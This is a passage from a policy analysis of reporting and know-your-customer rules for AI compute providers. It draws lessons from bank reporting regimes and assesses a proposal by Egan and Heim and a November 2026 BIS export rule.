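| The dangerous project uses compute that the rule covers | 50 percent | Compare newly released models with past reports |
| The provider files an accurate report | 60 percent | Send test customers |
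| An official recognizes the danger | 30 percent | Mix invented reports with real ones |
| The government acts in time | 30 percent | Run exercises |
| The action prevents the harm | 40 percent | Hardly testable |

Multiplying the five figures gives 1.08 percent, the share of the risk that the scheme would remove. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1 percent, the scheme would cut it by 0.0108 percentage points. That is an expected saving of $108 million a year, just enough to cover a cost of $100 million. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected saving is $10.8 million, about a tenth of the cost.

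The starting risk is still a guess, but the breakdown lets people identify exactly what they disagree about. It also shows where to spend money. If officials recognized 60 percent of dangerous projects instead of 30, the benefit would double, and training a few officials would probably cost less than collecting documents from thousands more customers. A bad result could show that the scheme is not worthwhile, but any other result would leave the question open.

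### Judge and Kashyap's principles for reform

Judge and Kashyap propose eight principles for improving bank reporting. They wrote only about finance, so the right-hand column extends their argument to compute.

| Principle | Possible application to compute |
|---|---|
| When a new threat appears, ask whether rebuilding part of the system would work better in the medium term than a quick fix | Consider a register of chips before giving cloud companies more duties |
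| Treat lost flexibility as a cost | Let the regulator change the threshold without a new law |
| Concentrate on the largest gap | Deal with owned data centers before small rental customers |
| Expect evasion to cross borders | Agree on matching rules with countries that have many data centers |
| Move enforcement money to where an extra dollar achieves most | Compare audits of paperwork with inspections that count chips |
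| Be realistic about resources, capacity, incentives and information | Do not require reports on work the provider cannot see |
| Start from existing protections for civil liberties and access to services, and justify any departure | Leave customers' code and data alone unless there is a strong reason |
| If several measures would achieve an aim, choose the one that does least harm to liberties and access | Consider shared detection of abuse before identity checks on everyone |

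According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the January 2024 proposal invited providers to suggest alternatives to KYC checks, including a consortium in which they would work together. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the conditions for exemption from the checks were so vague and extensive that meeting them could be harder than checking identities. If so, providers would have had little reason to try the less intrusive alternatives.

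Judge and Kashyap also explain why a government may keep an inefficient reporting system. Banks pay for most of the work. FinCEN's 2022 budget was under $200 million, while even the government's estimate puts private firms' spending at about $5 billion, more than 25 times as much. An agency has little reason to check whether it needs a report that others pay for. A compute regulator would have the same weak incentive, especially if it could add a question to a form without publishing what it costs firms to answer.

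### Five conditions for a compute rule

The banking record suggests conditions that a legislature could write into a compute rule from the start.

1. The rule should say who will read each kind of report and what decision it will inform. Banks still fill in a field for gender on cash reports that most law enforcement agencies rarely or never use.
2. The regulator should publish how many reports its staff opened and how many led them to do something, which most agencies that use bank reports do not record.
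3. Companies that file reports should hear which ones were useful. FinCEN's experience with Russian assets suggests that specific guidance improves what banks send.
4. The threshold should expire on a fixed date unless the regulator reviews and renews it, so that a missed review cannot leave an old figure in force, as happened with cash reports.
5. The regulator should measure costs before the rule takes effect and again afterward, including the work done before anyone fills in a form and the customers whom providers turn away.

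Some of these conditions need limits. If the regulator told a provider exactly why it had acted on a report, the provider might warn the customer, or the explanation might reach developers who wanted to avoid attention. With only a few developers above the threshold, even a yearly total could reveal which company the regulator had investigated. The regulator could delay publication by a year or two and give its detailed figures to an outside auditor in the meantime.

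The table applies the conditions to the fullest proposal and to the newest rule. Most entries for the rule rely on BIS's short announcement, which omits much of the detail in the full text.

| Condition | Egan and Heim's proposal | November 2026 export rule |
|---|---|---|
| A stated use for each report | Partly met | Met for license applications |
| A published rate of use | Not included | Not mentioned in the announcement |
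| Feedback to filers | Partly met | Applicants learn the decision |
| A scheduled review of the threshold | Partly met | Open to comment once |
| Costs measured before and after | Not included | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Egan and Heim describe the purposes of the reports in general terms, such as spotting sudden advances in AI and designing narrower export controls. They do not say what an official should do after learning that a well-known American company has ordered more chips than ever before. The official might call the company, ask to see its safety tests or simply record the order, and each response would require different information.

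On feedback, the proposal calls for industry to help design the scheme and for the regulator to act partly as a coach. That would help providers understand the rules, but it would not tell them whether a particular report was useful. The proposal also calls for regular reviews, which could lower the threshold, or raise it if society became better at coping with AI, but it sets no date for them. It calls for regular evaluation of the whole scheme too, and suggests that an existing federal advisory committee on AI set up a working group with members from government, industry and universities. That group would be a natural body to publish the rate of use and the costs. These requirements would be easy to add because the scheme is still only a proposal.

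The November rule is harder to judge by the same standards because it mostly requires licenses, not reports. It also has a narrower purpose, which is to close a way around existing BIS restrictions. Sanctions and chip export controls are closer precedents than the reports banks file on ordinary customers. We can therefore infer little about whether the rule will work from the weak results of suspicious activity reports, but the shell-company experiments are highly relevant to whether a data center can find a customer's true parent.

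BIS must read a license application to decide on it, and the applicant learns the result. The conditions matter more for the reports that exporters must file when they send chips to American-owned operations in Malaysia and the four other countries where BIS fears diversion. These reports would be useful only if BIS compared them with something else, such as an inspection that counts the chips. If nobody does that, the reports could go unused, as most cash reports do.

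The public can comment on the rule's threshold, but a single comment period doesn't commit BIS to regular reviews. BIS could promise to review the threshold every year, when it would know how many applications had come from operators whose customers were nowhere near training a leading model.

An estimate of the rule's costs should include idle chips and lost revenue as well as paperwork. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites assess whether to serve Chinese customers on separate compute. Chips set aside this way may sit idle while other customers wait. A data center that refuses Chinese customers will also lose revenue, even if it never sends BIS a form.

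Until existing data centers reach their licensing deadline in February 2027, BIS can ask each operator how much compute it supplied to companies from the countries concerned before the rule, how many customers used that compute, and what the checks cost. Once operators have dropped those customers or rearranged their business, BIS will find it much harder to learn how much remote access there was and how much of it the rule stopped.
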